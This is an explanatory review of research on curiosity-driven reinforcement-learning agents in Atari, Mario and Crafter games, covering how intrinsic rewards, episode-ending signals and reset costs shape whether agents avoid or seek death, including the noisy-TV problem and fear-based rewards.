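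One way to remove the bias is to stop assigning the end of an episode a value of zero. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* does this by learning a reward for the absorbing state and adding its discounted sum to the last step's reward. When Jena and colleagues tested a version of the method, it solved Empty every time and DoorKey in 83 percent of episodes, but GoToDoor in only 26 percent. They attribute the low GoToDoor score to the method giving every ending the same value, whether the agent reached the right door or a wrong one. Withholding the end-of-episode signal from a curious agent also replaces the zero, but with the estimated value of starting the game again.

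### When a bonus has nothing to add

If the task already rewards longer episodes, a positive bonus may not change behavior. Malegaonkar and colleagues found such a case in a memory task. The agent sees ten symbols one at a time and must then reproduce them in reverse order. The first mistake ends the episode. One version of the task gives a tenth of a point for each correct symbol, and the other gives the same total at the end.

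The researchers added two kinds of novelty bonus to six types of network. Neither kind changed the success rate by more than 0.08. One standard recurrent network, for example, reproduced the whole sequence about 90 percent of the time with or without a bonus. Their explanation is that the bonus and the task reward rank policies in the same order, so the bonus cannot change which policy is best.

The reason is the same as for survival bias. A nonnegative bonus adds up over time, and the agent can only get more time by giving more correct answers. Maximizing the bonus therefore means doing the task, whatever the bonus is supposed to measure. The experiment is a weaker test of this than the number of runs suggests, because one of the two bonuses was always zero. That bonus rewards seeing an observation for the first time, and the screen does not change while the agent is answering. Only the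 other bonus, which was about 0.015 per step, could have made a difference.

The argument also applies to *Breakout*, as long as the end-of-episode signal is used. The game rewards keeping the ball in play, and any positive reward per step favors the same behavior. A high score is therefore no evidence that the agent's particular curiosity reward was a good one.

### *Montezuma's Revenge* with and without the signal

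The most direct comparison for curious agents is the RND experiment in which non-episodic agents found more rooms than agents whose return stopped at game over. The non-episodic agents also got higher game scores, which Burda and colleagues recorded but did not use in training.

With a discount factor of 0.999, four of the five non-episodic runs reached a best score of 6,700. The average human score reported in the paper is 4,753, but an average is not directly comparable to a run's best score. The agents were not rewarded for scoring, but they had to pick up some of the items that give points, such as keys, to get into new rooms. Their scores were not consistently high, because they had no incentive to keep handling the same objects once the results became predictable.

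The advantage of a discount factor of 0.999 over 0.99 is less certain, because the paper also reports that the change made no significant difference.

The corridor example suggests why cutting off the return at death reduces exploration. For a risk that would permanently raise the frontier reward from 1 to 1.2, an agent without the signal needs a 74 percent chance of success with γ = 0.99 and only 30 percent with γ = 0.999. With the signal, it needs 83 percent in both cases, because the gain and the loss both grow tenfold when γ rises. A higher γ therefore no longer makes the agent more willing to take the risk.

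The signal can also trap an agent at a dead end. Death would end the return, so the agent gets more by staying and collecting any remaining reward until time runs out. If the return continues past death, the agent can do better by dying and starting again, perhaps by a different route.

Both explanations fit the result, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The first resembles the argument Burda and colleagues made with their example of Alice.

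The advantage of the non-episodic return shrank when Burda and colleagues added the game score as a second reward with its own episodic return. The agents still found more rooms than when both returns were episodic, but their average scores were about the same. The researchers think this is probably because the score helps the agent keep useful behavior that it would otherwise drop once the behavior became familiar.

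### Checking a claim that survival emerged

When an agent learns to survive without a reward for doing so, the possible explanations depend on whether the training software withheld the end-of-episode signal at death and whether the researchers also trained the agent on a constant reward.

| Reward during training | Signal sent at death | Signal withheld at death |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, such as +1 per step | The agent learns to prolong the episode | Every policy has the same return, so the agent learns no preference |
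| Curiosity | Survival bias is enough to explain long episodes | Survival bias is absent, so long episodes need another explanation, such as the reset cost |

If the agents received the end-of-episode signal, the curious agent should be compared with one given a constant reward. If both live equally long, curiosity has not improved survival, though it may still have made the agent explore more. A fair comparison would test several sizes of constant reward, since the walker experiments show how much the size matters.

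If the end-of-episode signal was off, the constant-reward agent shows how long an agent lasts when its reward is the same whether it lives or dies. A curious agent that outlives it must be responding to differences in the curiosity reward, but it may simply have found a safe spot with an endless supply of unpredictable events. To find out whether it was avoiding the reset, researchers would have to look at where it spends its time or change where it restarts.

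## What reward-free agents did in games

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues reported that an agent driven only by curiosity learned to dodge and kill enemies in *Super Mario Bros.* A year later, Burda and colleagues trained agents on many more games and withheld the end-of-episode signal, which rules out survival bias. Neither team counted deaths, so the evidence that their agents avoided dying comes from game scores, distances, episode lengths and videos.

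### Mario on one level

Pathak and colleagues trained their agent on the first level of the game. At each step the agent saw the four latest frames as small grayscale images and picked one of 14 button combinations, which the software held for six frames. Tall pipes and wide gaps are hard to clear by accident because the agent may have to pick the same action 12 times in a row.

The agent got through more than 30 percent of the level. Pathak and colleagues write that it also learned to kill or dodge enemies and avoid fatal events, and they refer readers to a video. They offer one possible reason, which they did not test experimentally. An agent killed early sees only a small part of the game, so its curiosity runs out. To stay curious, it has to learn to deal with enemies, because the new parts of the game lie beyond them. This is an informal version of the reset cost.

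After 1.5 million training iterations, the agent tended either to stop early or to go a long way. It covered 711 units on average, but only half of its attempts got past 200. About 35 percent got past 400, and about as many got past 600, so almost no attempt ended between those two marks. For the average to reach 711, the attempts that got past 600 must have averaged more than 1,500 units. When an attempt stopped early, Mario may have died or been stuck against a pipe, and the distances don't distinguish the two.

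Pathak and colleagues then ran the same agent on other levels without further training. It covered an average of 319 units on the third level, which looks much like the first, but only 32 on the second, which has a dark background. An agent with a general skill for avoiding enemies would have done better, so much of what it had learned depended on how the screen looked. More curiosity training on the second level raised the average to 466, compared with 400 for an agent that trained only on that level for the same number of iterations. The researchers suggest that the second level is a more dangerous place to learn the basics.

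The result also depends on whether the agent's return stopped at death, which it probably did. Pathak and colleagues based their published code on an open-source version of their learning algorithm that gives zero value to everything after an episode ends, whether by death or by time limit. If they kept this part, survival bias could have taught Mario to dodge enemies even if the start of the level had been as interesting as the frontier. They also write that an agent that falls into a pit and dies receives "no further rewards from the environment," which fits a return that stops at death but could simply mean that the episode was over.

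Their experiments in Doom avoid this problem because the agent could not die there. An episode ended when the agent found the vest or after 2,100 steps. Trained on curiosity alone, the agent learned to walk along corridors and through doorways and often crossed the whole map, while an agent that moved at random tended to get stuck against walls. Curiosity can therefore teach an agent to get around well without any threat of death. In Mario, getting around well includes jumping over pits and enemies, so some of the apparent caution may be a by-product of learning to move to the right.

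### Mario on many levels

The 2018 Mario agent trained for about 100 times as long, with a more stable learning algorithm and without the end-of-episode signal. Burda and colleagues ran it with 128 copies of the game in parallel and again with 2,048. The larger run discovered 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. It also reached the same performance with fewer network updates, though each update used 16 times as much play. The researchers say they were measuring performance, not how efficiently the agent used its experience.

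This is better evidence than the 2017 result because survival bias cannot explain it. However, the number of levels measures only the furthest point that any copy reached, so an agent can discover 11 levels and still die often.

*marai agent* (2019), an independent replication, used only 8 copies of the game and trained a new agent on each of 14 levels that its developers considered interesting, for up to 350 hours of play per level. The agents finished 8 of the 14 levels, some consistently and others rarely, and an agent that had finished a level did not always finish it again. On one castle level that the agent finished, the boss, Bowser, still killed it frequently. On another level that the agent failed, flying bullets and hammer-throwing enemies often killed it.

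Some agents went through periods of standing still or pushing against a wall, which usually ended with more training. During these periods an agent may rarely die and have long episodes, but it has not learned to deal with danger.

The replication also describes a reward for dying that the formula for the reward lost in a reset leaves out. When Mario dies, the screen goes black, and then the level reappears. Both changes are large and hard to predict, so dying earns a curiosity reward comparable to that for entering a new level. An agent that considered only its next reward would therefore seek out death. The developers argue that counting future rewards prevents this, because almost everything after the restart is predictable and moving right earns more in the long run. They give no measurements of the rewards. In the long corridor, with γ = 0.99, dying would increase the agent's total discounted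 reward if the surprise were worth more than the 57 it loses by going back to the start.

One of the levels the agent failed is a maze, where a wrong turn sends Mario back to an earlier point without killing him. If going back to familiar places teaches an agent to avoid whatever sent it there, the agent should have learned the right route. It may have failed anyway because it saw only three frames at a time, covering a fifth of a second, so it could not remember which way it had gone before.

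The developers also cropped the top of the screen, which shows the score and the remaining lives. Mario had three lives per run, but the agent could not see how many were left, so it could not learn to be more careful on the last one.

### *Breakout*

In *Breakout*, the curious agents' scores rose during training even though their reward did not include the score. Burda and colleagues give two reasons. The remaining bricks form a more complicated pattern with every hit, so the game gets harder to predict the longer the agent keeps the ball in play. Running out of lives also restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and finds predictable, so it "tries to stay alive to be curious by avoiding reset by death."

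The two reasons apply at different times. A player of *Breakout* has five balls, and the wall comes back only after the last one is lost. Since the software repeated each action for four frames, the agent made about 15 decisions per second. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss a minute away keeps only about 0.01 percent of its weight. If the agent can keep each ball in play for a while, the reset has almost no effect on how it plays the first few balls.

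A simpler explanation fits the agent's play on the first four balls. A moving ball and breaking bricks are harder to predict than an empty court, so the agent gets more curiosity reward in the next few seconds if it hits the ball than if it misses. Longer games would then result from seeking this short-term reward, and the reset would matter only near the end of the game. Burda and colleagues did not separate the effect of this reward from that of the reset, and a rising score is consistent with both.

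### Pong against the computer and against itself

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. The first to 21 points wins. As the curious agent trained against the computer, its games got longer while its score stopped improving. Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent was maximizing the number of bounces rather than its score.

Atari Pong's scoring rules support this. The score is the agent's points minus the computer's, so a score of −10 means that the agent lost 21 to 11, after 32 points. If the score stays about the same, so does the number of points, and a longer game must come from longer rallies, so the agent had become better at keeping the ball in play but not at winning.

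Pong is a useful check on how to interpret episode lengths because nothing dies in it. After a miss, the game serves a new ball and play continues on the same court. Episodes still got longer, which suggests that a curious agent can prolong a game simply because more happens while the ball is in play.

Burda and colleagues then asked how much of this depended on the computer opponent, which plays by fixed rules. They trained one network to control both paddles, with shared early layers and a separate output for each side. Since the agent was playing against itself, the score was not a useful measure, so they reported episode length instead. The rallies grew longer until they exceeded the number of steps the Atari emulator could handle. The emulator then began to cycle randomly through background colors and stopped responding to the agent's actions, and the policy broke down.

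Both paddles received the same curiosity reward, so neither gained by making the other miss. The result shows that two players rewarded for surprise will cooperate to keep a rally going. It gives little evidence about whether an agent would protect itself from an opponent trying to end the game.

Burda and colleagues saw similar behavior in a simulated robot task with one paddle and two balls. The agent learned to intercept and strike balls that came near it, and the researchers measured its progress by counting bounces.

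### Forty-eight Atari games and random play

Burda and colleagues also compared curious agents with random play on 48 Atari games. In the main text, agents whose curiosity used features from the inverse model, which guesses the agent's actions, scored more than random play in 75 percent of the games, compared with 70 percent for agents that used a fixed random network. The appendix figures, counted over most of the training process, are 71 and 67 percent, about two games fewer for each method.

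The advantage over random play is probably real. If a curious agent were no better than random play, it would win about half the comparisons, and would win 34 or more out of 48 by luck only about three times in a thousand. But random play is a weak baseline in games where an untrained player soon loses, and a count of wins doesn't measure their size. The curious agents' scores approached those of agents trained on the score itself in some games and were close to random in others.

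In a few games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents did worse than random play. The researchers suggest that the score may have little to do with what the agent explores, or that the agent may explore badly. In some games the agent appeared to be minimizing its score. A low score in *Atlantis* may well go with an early end, because the player defends a city and the game ends when the city falls. A low score in *Ice Hockey* doesn't indicate an early end, because the game runs on a clock and the score depends only on goals.

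The appendix also plots average episode length, which is closer to a measure of survival, for eight of the Atari games and Mario. Burda and colleagues comment only on the Pong curve. The data they released with their code contain the raw game scores behind the paper's main comparison.

Even a curve of average episode lengths could understate the progress of an agent that had become very good at surviving, because episodes may be capped. By default, the code of *Dynamic Bottleneck* (2021), a later curiosity method whose developers compared it with the 2018 one, ends every Atari episode after 4,500 steps, or five minutes of play. It also withholds the end-of-episode signal by default. An agent that never dies would therefore still return to the start every five minutes, and the learning algorithm could not distinguish this from a death.

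In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where careless movement is quickly fatal, Burda and colleagues found that agents trained only on the RND reward consistently reached more than half of the first level's rooms. The agents must have got past some traps to do so, but they may have died many times in each one first.

### Open-world games since 2025

Researchers also test reward-free agents in open-world survival games such as Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player must maintain its health, food, water and energy while gathering materials, building tools and avoiding monsters. Crafter would be good for studying death avoidance because an agent can die from neglecting its needs as well as by accident. But two recent studies of reward-free agents in such games mainly measured how much the agents discovered.

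Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared agents with adults and children who played Crafter for up to 20 minutes without being told a goal. They trained 13 agents on each of two kinds of intrinsic reward, one for visiting varied states and one for gaining information, for a million steps per agent. These agents did worse than adults on every score, and worse than agents trained on a reward designed for the game on most scores.

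The five scores measured achievements, such as making a tool for the first time, and the share of the map the player visited. None counted deaths or steps survived. Map coverage depends partly on survival, because a dead agent stops exploring, but an agent that travels far and dies can cover more ground than one that stays near water and lives. Crafter also creates a new map for every episode, so a reset should be less of a setback for an agent than in Mario or *Breakout*.

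Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (*Temporal Representations for Exploration*, 2026) tested a new curiosity reward in Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter. Their method trains a network to recognize which later states tend to follow from a given state and action. The reward is high when the network does poorly at linking the current state and action to a later state from the same run, so the agent seeks situations with outcomes that are hard to predict. They compared the method with RND, the 2017 curiosity module, and another novelty reward, again using achievements as the measure.

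This reward might encourage survival in a way that the older rewards do not. The later state has to come from the same run, and states close in time are usually easier to link than distant ones. If a run stops at death, an agent's last steps can be linked only to states that come soon after them, so those steps would earn less reward. Mohamed and colleagues do not present their method as a way to make agents survive, and testing whether it does would require an experiment that counts deaths.

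*CrafterDojo* (2025) describes an expert Crafter agent that, unlike reward-free agents, was rewarded for unlocking achievements. Without a penalty for dying, it had little reason to survive once it could unlock nothing more, and it ended its episodes early. With a penalty, it lived longer and scored higher, partly because it had time to find diamonds and wait for crops to ripen. The expert also learned to build a shelter on water before sleeping, block arrows with stones and lay a path across water.

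This agent was trained with reward, so it cannot show what curiosity does. It does show that a dangerous game does not by itself produce an agent that stays alive. The expert needed the prospect of future reward as an incentive to survive, and the penalty replaced that incentive when the achievements ran out. Whether a curious agent would try to survive in the same position would depend on whether the world still surprised it.

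### What the scores leave open

Games are built so that players who stay alive see new things. In *Mario* the new scenery is on the right, past the enemies. In *Breakout* the unusual patterns of bricks appear only if the ball stays in play. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers arrange games as a series of lessons that lead the player onward, and that this is why curiosity and the game score so often align. Pathak and colleagues say something similar about the first levels of *Mario*.

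These results on death avoidance may therefore not carry over to environments that nobody designed for players. Dying deters a curious agent when it sends the agent back to a start that is less interesting than the frontier, and game designers usually make sure that it is. An office building or a desert isn't arranged this way. A curious robot there might find the most surprising thing right next to its charging station, or at the bottom of a staircase.

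The reset explanation is also still an inference, because no run in the 2018 study changed where the agent went after a death. The Atari settings in *Dynamic Bottleneck* vary the start slightly by making the agent wait up to 30 frames before it can act, but that is at most half a second in the same opening scene.

The videos show what an agent can do but seldom how often it does it. The developers of the Mario replication cut lives in which Mario died before reaching a checkpoint from their videos. For each level, they showed the fastest run that finished it or, if none did, the run that got furthest. This is a sensible way to show progress, but viewers would overestimate how well the agent survives.

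### Experiments that would isolate the cause

Researchers could study death avoidance without changing the training. They could record every death and track the number of deaths per step from the start of training to the end. They would also need to note how each episode ended, so that a time limit or a finished level does not count as a death, and mark periods when the agent was stuck. Random play and an untrained network would provide comparisons. For *Breakout*, the same recordings would show whether the agent misses less often on its last ball than on its first.

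One could test the reset explanation directly by changing where the agent restarts. Game emulators can save a game at any moment and reload it later, so one group of curious agents could return to the start after each death and another to a point a few seconds before the death. Both groups would train without the end-of-episode signal. If agents learn to avoid death because it sends them back to the start, the second group should die more often, since each death sets it back only a few seconds. If the two groups die equally often, the agents must be learning to survive for some other reason, such as the steady surprises they get from keeping a ball in play.

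A third experiment would make *Breakout* end after a single missed ball. Every miss would then reset the game, so the agent should protect its first ball as carefully as it used to protect its last.

| Experiment | If the reset teaches caution | If the agent only seeks activity in the next few seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the first and last balls in *Breakout* | Fewer misses on the last ball | About the same rate on every ball |
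| Restart a few seconds before each death | More deaths | Little change |
| End *Breakout* after one missed ball | Fewer misses | Little change |

The first row is conclusive only if the agent's network uses the display of remaining lives. An agent that ignores the display will play every ball the same way, whatever the cause.

Researchers should also test how much the moment of death affects the agent's behavior. They could set the curiosity reward to zero for the black screen and the restart and leave everything else alone. If the agent then died less often, the reward for the surprise of dying had been making it die more, and the published results would understate how strongly the rest of the reward favors staying alive. If nothing changed, the agent had probably learned to predict the black screen long before.

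Each of these comparisons would need more than the three runs per game that Burda and colleagues usually used. The number of resets can differ greatly between runs of the same algorithm, as it did for the two-legged robot that Wan and colleagues trained. Game scores averaged over three runs can show that an agent learned something, but with so few runs, random variation could easily hide a moderate difference in death rates between two groups of agents.

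## When curiosity leads agents toward danger

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues write that to a curious agent, death is something "to be avoided only if it is boring." Death is not always boring in games, where losing a life, or nearly losing one, can be among the more surprising events on the screen. A curious agent also loses little by dying if the furthest part of the game it has reached is no longer interesting.

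### The surprise of dying

Burda and colleagues plotted the RND bonus over the first episode of *Montezuma's Revenge* in which the agent picked up a torch. They numbered 21 spikes and matched most of them to events. Four coincided with lost lives and eight with narrow escapes from an enemy, so more than half involved danger. Others coincided with passing difficult obstacles or picking up objects. One of the lost lives coincided with the large spike at the end, which they attribute to the torch.

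The agent was already experienced, having passed 17 rooms in that episode. Burda and colleagues say the smaller spikes mark fairly rare events that the agent had nevertheless experienced several times. The surprise of dying therefore shrinks slowly with practice.

The formula for the reset cost leaves this surprise out. If D is the intrinsic reward for the death itself, then

net cost of dying = reset cost − D

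and dying pays whenever D is larger than the reset cost. Take the long corridor with γ = 0.99, and suppose the first fall into a pit is worth D = 20 and later falls are worth 20/√N, where N is the number of falls so far. If the frontier is only 10 steps from the start, the reset cost is about 8.6. The first five falls pay, because the fifth is still worth 8.9. The sixth is worth 8.2 and does not. If the frontier is 100 steps away, the reset cost is 57 and no fall pays.

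D matters more when the agent has extra lives. Losing an early life only brings the reset closer, a loss of about 6.6 in the earlier example, so a much smaller surprise is enough to make losing that life worthwhile.

Screen effects can steer a curious agent. OpenAI reported that its agent learned to play *Bowling* better than agents trained directly on a capped version of the score. Its researchers think the agent was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes unpredictably after a strike. In a game that flashes after a death, the same attraction would encourage the agent to die.

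### Dancing with skulls

The eight narrow escapes in the plot suggest a second problem. An agent can earn novelty reward by staying close to danger without dying. Burda and colleagues saw RND agents do this in *Montezuma's Revenge* and called it "dancing with skulls." The agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They behaved similarly in *Pitfall!*

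The researchers suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience. A clumsy agent next to a skull soon dies and goes back to safer rooms, so the predictor trains mostly on safe frames. Its error stays higher on frames near the skull, and so does the agent's reward for reaching them.

An agent can seek danger and still avoid death. Suppose an agent has explored everything it can reach and gets a reward of 0.1 per step on safe ground, including on the way back from the start after a death. Jumping over a deadly skull gives 0.3 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a walk back of 100 steps, each death loses the agent about 13 in discounted reward, so it benefits from dodging well. Even if it dies often, it never gets less reward than an agent that stands in safety, because the walk back gives as much reward as standing still. The agent therefore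 does best by going to the skull and trying not to touch it.

These agents received the game score as well as a curiosity reward, and they often settled into this pattern once they had collected all the points they could get reliably. The score then gave them little reason to stay alive, since its return ended at game over and they expected few further points. Burda and colleagues describe the behavior but do not report how often it occurred, how long it lasted or how many lives the agents lost to it. The pattern may fade with more training, since frames near the skull should become familiar as the agent keeps jumping.

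### When the novelty runs out

A curious agent avoids death because it can discover more by staying alive. Pathak and colleagues found two places in *Super Mario Bros.* where their agent had almost nothing left to discover.

The first is a pit 38 percent of the way through the opening level, which they give as one reason the agent got no further. Jumping it takes a very specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that got each press right 90 percent of the time would complete 15 of them about one time in five, and one that got each press right half the time would succeed about once in 33,000 attempts. Every failure ends in death, so the agent never sees the other side and has no evidence that the level continues. As the stretch before the pit becomes familiar, the reward there falls toward the reward at the start. The reset cost falls too, so the agent has less and less reason to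 avoid the pit.

The second place is a hard spot on the third level, where the agent trained on the first level got stuck. Before any further training, half of its attempts on the third level got past 200 units. After 1.5 million iterations there with curiosity as the only reward, just 1.5 percent did, and its average distance had fallen from 319 units to 97.5. The researchers say the agent hit a "curiosity blockade" and compare the result to boredom. It still did better than agents trained only on the third level, which averaged 12 units after 1.5 million iterations and 42 after 5 million.

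One possible reason a skill decays when the reward disappears is that algorithms of this kind usually include a small bonus for varying their actions. With no other reward to oppose it, that bonus would gradually make the policy more random, even though zero reward by itself gives no reason to change. Pathak and colleagues did not test this explanation.

RND agents face a similar problem. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), a serious drawback of the method is that the reward disappears over time because the predictor network adapts too well. The RND team found no such effect in its test with handwritten digits, but that test was far smaller than its game experiments, in which agents saw billions of frames.

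### The noisy TV

Curiosity can also last too long. In the noisy-TV problem, named after a television showing static, an agent rewarded for prediction errors collects reward from a random event indefinitely.

Burda and colleagues compared RND with forward prediction in *Montezuma's Revenge* by changing only the predictor's task, so that it had to predict features of the next frame from the current frame and action. The resulting agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game randomly repeats actions, so no model could predict whether one more step from the edge of a room would take the agent across.

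A short calculation shows why the reward never runs out. Suppose one outcome has probability p, the other has probability 1 − p, and their features are a distance d apart. The best prediction is the weighted average of the two outcomes, and its expected squared error is

p(1 − p)d²

With p = 1/4 and d = 1, the agent receives a reward of about 0.19 for each attempt, however long it trains. A new stretch of the game might give a reward of 1 at first, but that reward falls below 0.19 as the model learns the stretch.

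This agent averaged 400 points at the end of training, compared with 8,152 for the RND agent and 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity reward. On *Private Eye*, where Burda and colleagues saw similar behavior, it averaged 33 points, compared with 8,666 for RND and 105 for the agent with no curiosity reward. All the agents were rewarded for the game score, so this agent's added curiosity reward did more harm than good.

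An agent in this position could still score well on survival, because it stays alive as long as the doorway is safe, even though it explores nothing. The reward at the doorway stays above the reward in familiar areas, so what the agent would lose by dying and being reset does not fade as it would at an ordinary frontier. The agent therefore keeps a reason to avoid death long after it has stopped learning.

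In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues carried out the thought experiment. They put a TV in a nine-room maze with a reward in the last room and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the agent would keep changing channels even after it had seen every show, because it still could not predict which one came next. They also found that the source of surprise need not be random. In one 3D maze, the agent carried a laser-like gadget that left marks on the walls. An agent with the 2017 curiosity module kept marking walls instead of looking for the goal, because its model could not predict the marks, though a better model could have.

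The 2017 module filters out some noise. When Pathak and colleagues replaced 40 percent of the agent's view in Doom with static, the agent still learned to reach the vest every time. The module's features record information that helps predict the agent's action, and the static did not help. The module does not filter out a TV that the agent controls with a remote, because the agent's actions change the picture.

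RND does not have to predict an unpredictable next frame, because its target always gives the same output for the same frame. OpenAI described the method in 2018 as "immune to the noisy-TV problem," but later work contradicts this. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) put a noisy TV in one room of a small grid world and compared RND with an agent that learns to reach a given goal. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the TV room. RND rewards new states, and each new picture on the TV is a new state. The comparison does not show how much of that time was due to the TV, since an RND agent may visit side rooms more often anyway.

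Researchers have tried to fix this by rewarding improvement in prediction, as Schmidhuber did in 1991. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train one network to predict the next frame and a second to estimate how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The reward is the estimated old error minus the new one. Static produces the same error before and after the update, so it gives no reward on average. This also removes the steady reward that would keep an agent alive in front of a TV. Once the model no longer improves anywhere, the agent has no reason to prefer living to dying.

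Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) proved in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that attraction to noise can be the best possible policy, not just a result of imperfect learning. In their example, an alarm will ring either once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off, or keep running the display, which shows random digits and colors by a rule the agent already knows.

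Either choice gives the agent two bits of surprise on the first step. After that, the running display gives one more bit at every update and the dark display gives none. A policy that maximizes surprise therefore skips the inspection for every discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy that maximizes a count-based reward over 64 steps or more also skips it. The alarm in the proof is harmless, but if it signaled something fatal, these agents would have passed up a free warning.

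### Forgetting what was dangerous

Even an agent that has learned to avoid death can forget how. Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe how this happens when a neural network stores what the agent knows:

1. The agent dies often, and the network learns low values for the moves that lead to death.
2. The agent stops making those moves, so its new experience contains almost no deaths.
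3. The network keeps training on this experience. Its weights adjust to safe situations, and nothing holds down its estimates for dangerous ones.
4. The estimates drift until a fatal move looks good again, and the agent dies.

An agent that kept a separate number for each state would not have this problem, because changing one entry leaves the others alone.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return from each possible action. In their toy game Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands but dies if it goes over the top. The solution is to turn back above a certain height. The DQN quickly found a nearly optimal version of this rule, but then kept switching between it and always walking uphill. Its death rate settled at a constant level, even with more training. A variant that learned from the actions it actually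 took, as the curious game agents do, did not solve the problem.

A method called intrinsic fear trains a second network to predict the probability that the agent will die within the next few steps. Its training data has equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so it still includes deaths after they become rare. The algorithm multiplies the predicted probability by a constant and subtracts the result from the agent's learning target.

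On Adventure Seeker, every agent with the fear network eventually stopped dying. On Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a standard DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times, while some agents with the fear network failed only a few hundred times. When the fear network reacted only in the last five moves before a failure, the warning came too late to keep the pole balanced. On the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent with the fear network scored much higher but died about as often, so it seems to have accepted the risk of dying to score more points.

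These agents learned from designer-supplied rewards, but the argument depends only on the network and its data, so it should apply to curious agents too. Their curiosity model may also forget what dying looks like, because it too trains on experience with few deaths, and the surprise D would then rise again. Deaths caused by the game's randomly repeated actions would slow both kinds of forgetting. Burda and colleagues did not count deaths, so their results don't show whether either kind happened.

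An agent with perfect memory can also become less cautious. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) formally analyzes an idealized agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. If the agent survives despite a real chance of death, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe.

A mistake made while exploring can be permanent if the agent can't be reset. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that eventually perform optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. They proved that such agents have to keep trying everything, so with probability 1, an agent either destroys itself or becomes incapacitated, meaning it permanently loses the ability to destroy itself. For example, if an agent has a 1 percent chance of destroying itself on each try, and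 the opportunity keeps returning, the chance that it has done so passes 99 percent after about 460 tries.

The theorem assumes that the environment does not offer nearly maximal reward forever. It does not apply to the curious game agents, which have no guarantee of optimality and lose interest in what they have practiced. But it means that exploring more thoroughly does not protect an agent where death is permanent. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

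### Learning fear from examples

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, also supply knowledge of danger from outside the agent. They argue that an explicit avoidance reward is necessary because death often ends the episode without a penalty, so an agent that has never found any reward loses nothing by dying. Learning from repeated deaths would also be impractical for a robot, which might break the first time. Young animals instead learn much of their fear from parents and peers.

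Sidewalk is a 3D test environment in which the agent must walk along a sidewalk to a goal without stepping into the street. Episodes last at most 150 steps. The researchers recorded 38 short sequences in which an agent approached the fatal area within three actions, and 38 in which it moved elsewhere. A network with an external memory learned to distinguish the two kinds of sequence. During training, it compared the agent's last three views with the stored examples and gave the agent a negative reward if they looked enough like an approach to danger. With a low similarity threshold, even a vague resemblance led to a penalty, and raising the threshold limited penalties to close matches.

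They compared this with an agent without a fear reward and with an older method that judges danger from a single image. Each result is an average over five runs of 1,000 episodes.

| Fear reward | Episode length (steps) | Penalty per episode | Penalty per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Single image | 61 | −29.6 | −0.49 |
| Sequence, threshold 0.25 | 129 | −6.2 | −0.05 |
| Sequence, threshold 0.60 | 135 | −3.6 | −0.03 |
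| Sequence, threshold 0.95 | 108 | −9.5 | −0.09 |

The last column is the penalty divided by the episode length. The best setting kept agents alive about 20 steps longer, with a spread of roughly 8 to 11 steps around each of the two averages. Episodes were slightly shorter with the strictest threshold than with no fear. None of the agents learned the task. Their average reward for reaching the goal was at most 0.001, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that starts from a known good policy. Sanchez and colleagues compare the behavior at low thresholds to an anxiety disorder, in which a person treats harmless features as threats.

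The single-image method halved the agent's lifespan because it always gave at least a small penalty. Sanchez and colleagues explain that a constant penalty encourages the agent to die sooner, which is the reverse of survival bias. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* shows that idealized agents respond to the sign of their rewards in the same way.

Among the four agents with a fear reward, the larger the penalty per step, the shorter the episode. This may also be because the penalties made survival less rewarding, but it may simply be because an agent that walks closer to the street collects more penalties and dies sooner. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give another group of agents the same average penalty at every step, whether or not danger was near.

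## Survival in agents with other built-in drives

Curiosity makes an agent careful in some environments and reckless in others. Agents with other built-in drives help separate the effects of curiosity from the effects of how designers model death. Researchers have built agents that seek variety and agents that seek the familiar, and both kinds learned to stay alive.

### Agents that seek variety

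Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent makes its own future as varied as possible. They measure variety by entropy, which is high when many outcomes are equally likely and zero when only one is possible:

H = −Σ p ln p

An agent that chooses among nine actions with equal probability has an action entropy of ln 9, or 2.20. If it picks one action 90 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly, the entropy falls to 0.53. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of two entropies:

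V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ (α × H(action) + β × H(next state))]

The weight α sets how much varied actions count toward the reward, and β sets how much unpredictable results count. Most of the experiments use α = 1 and β = 0, so the reward depends only on how varied the agent's actions are. Unlike a curiosity reward, this reward does not fade with experience.

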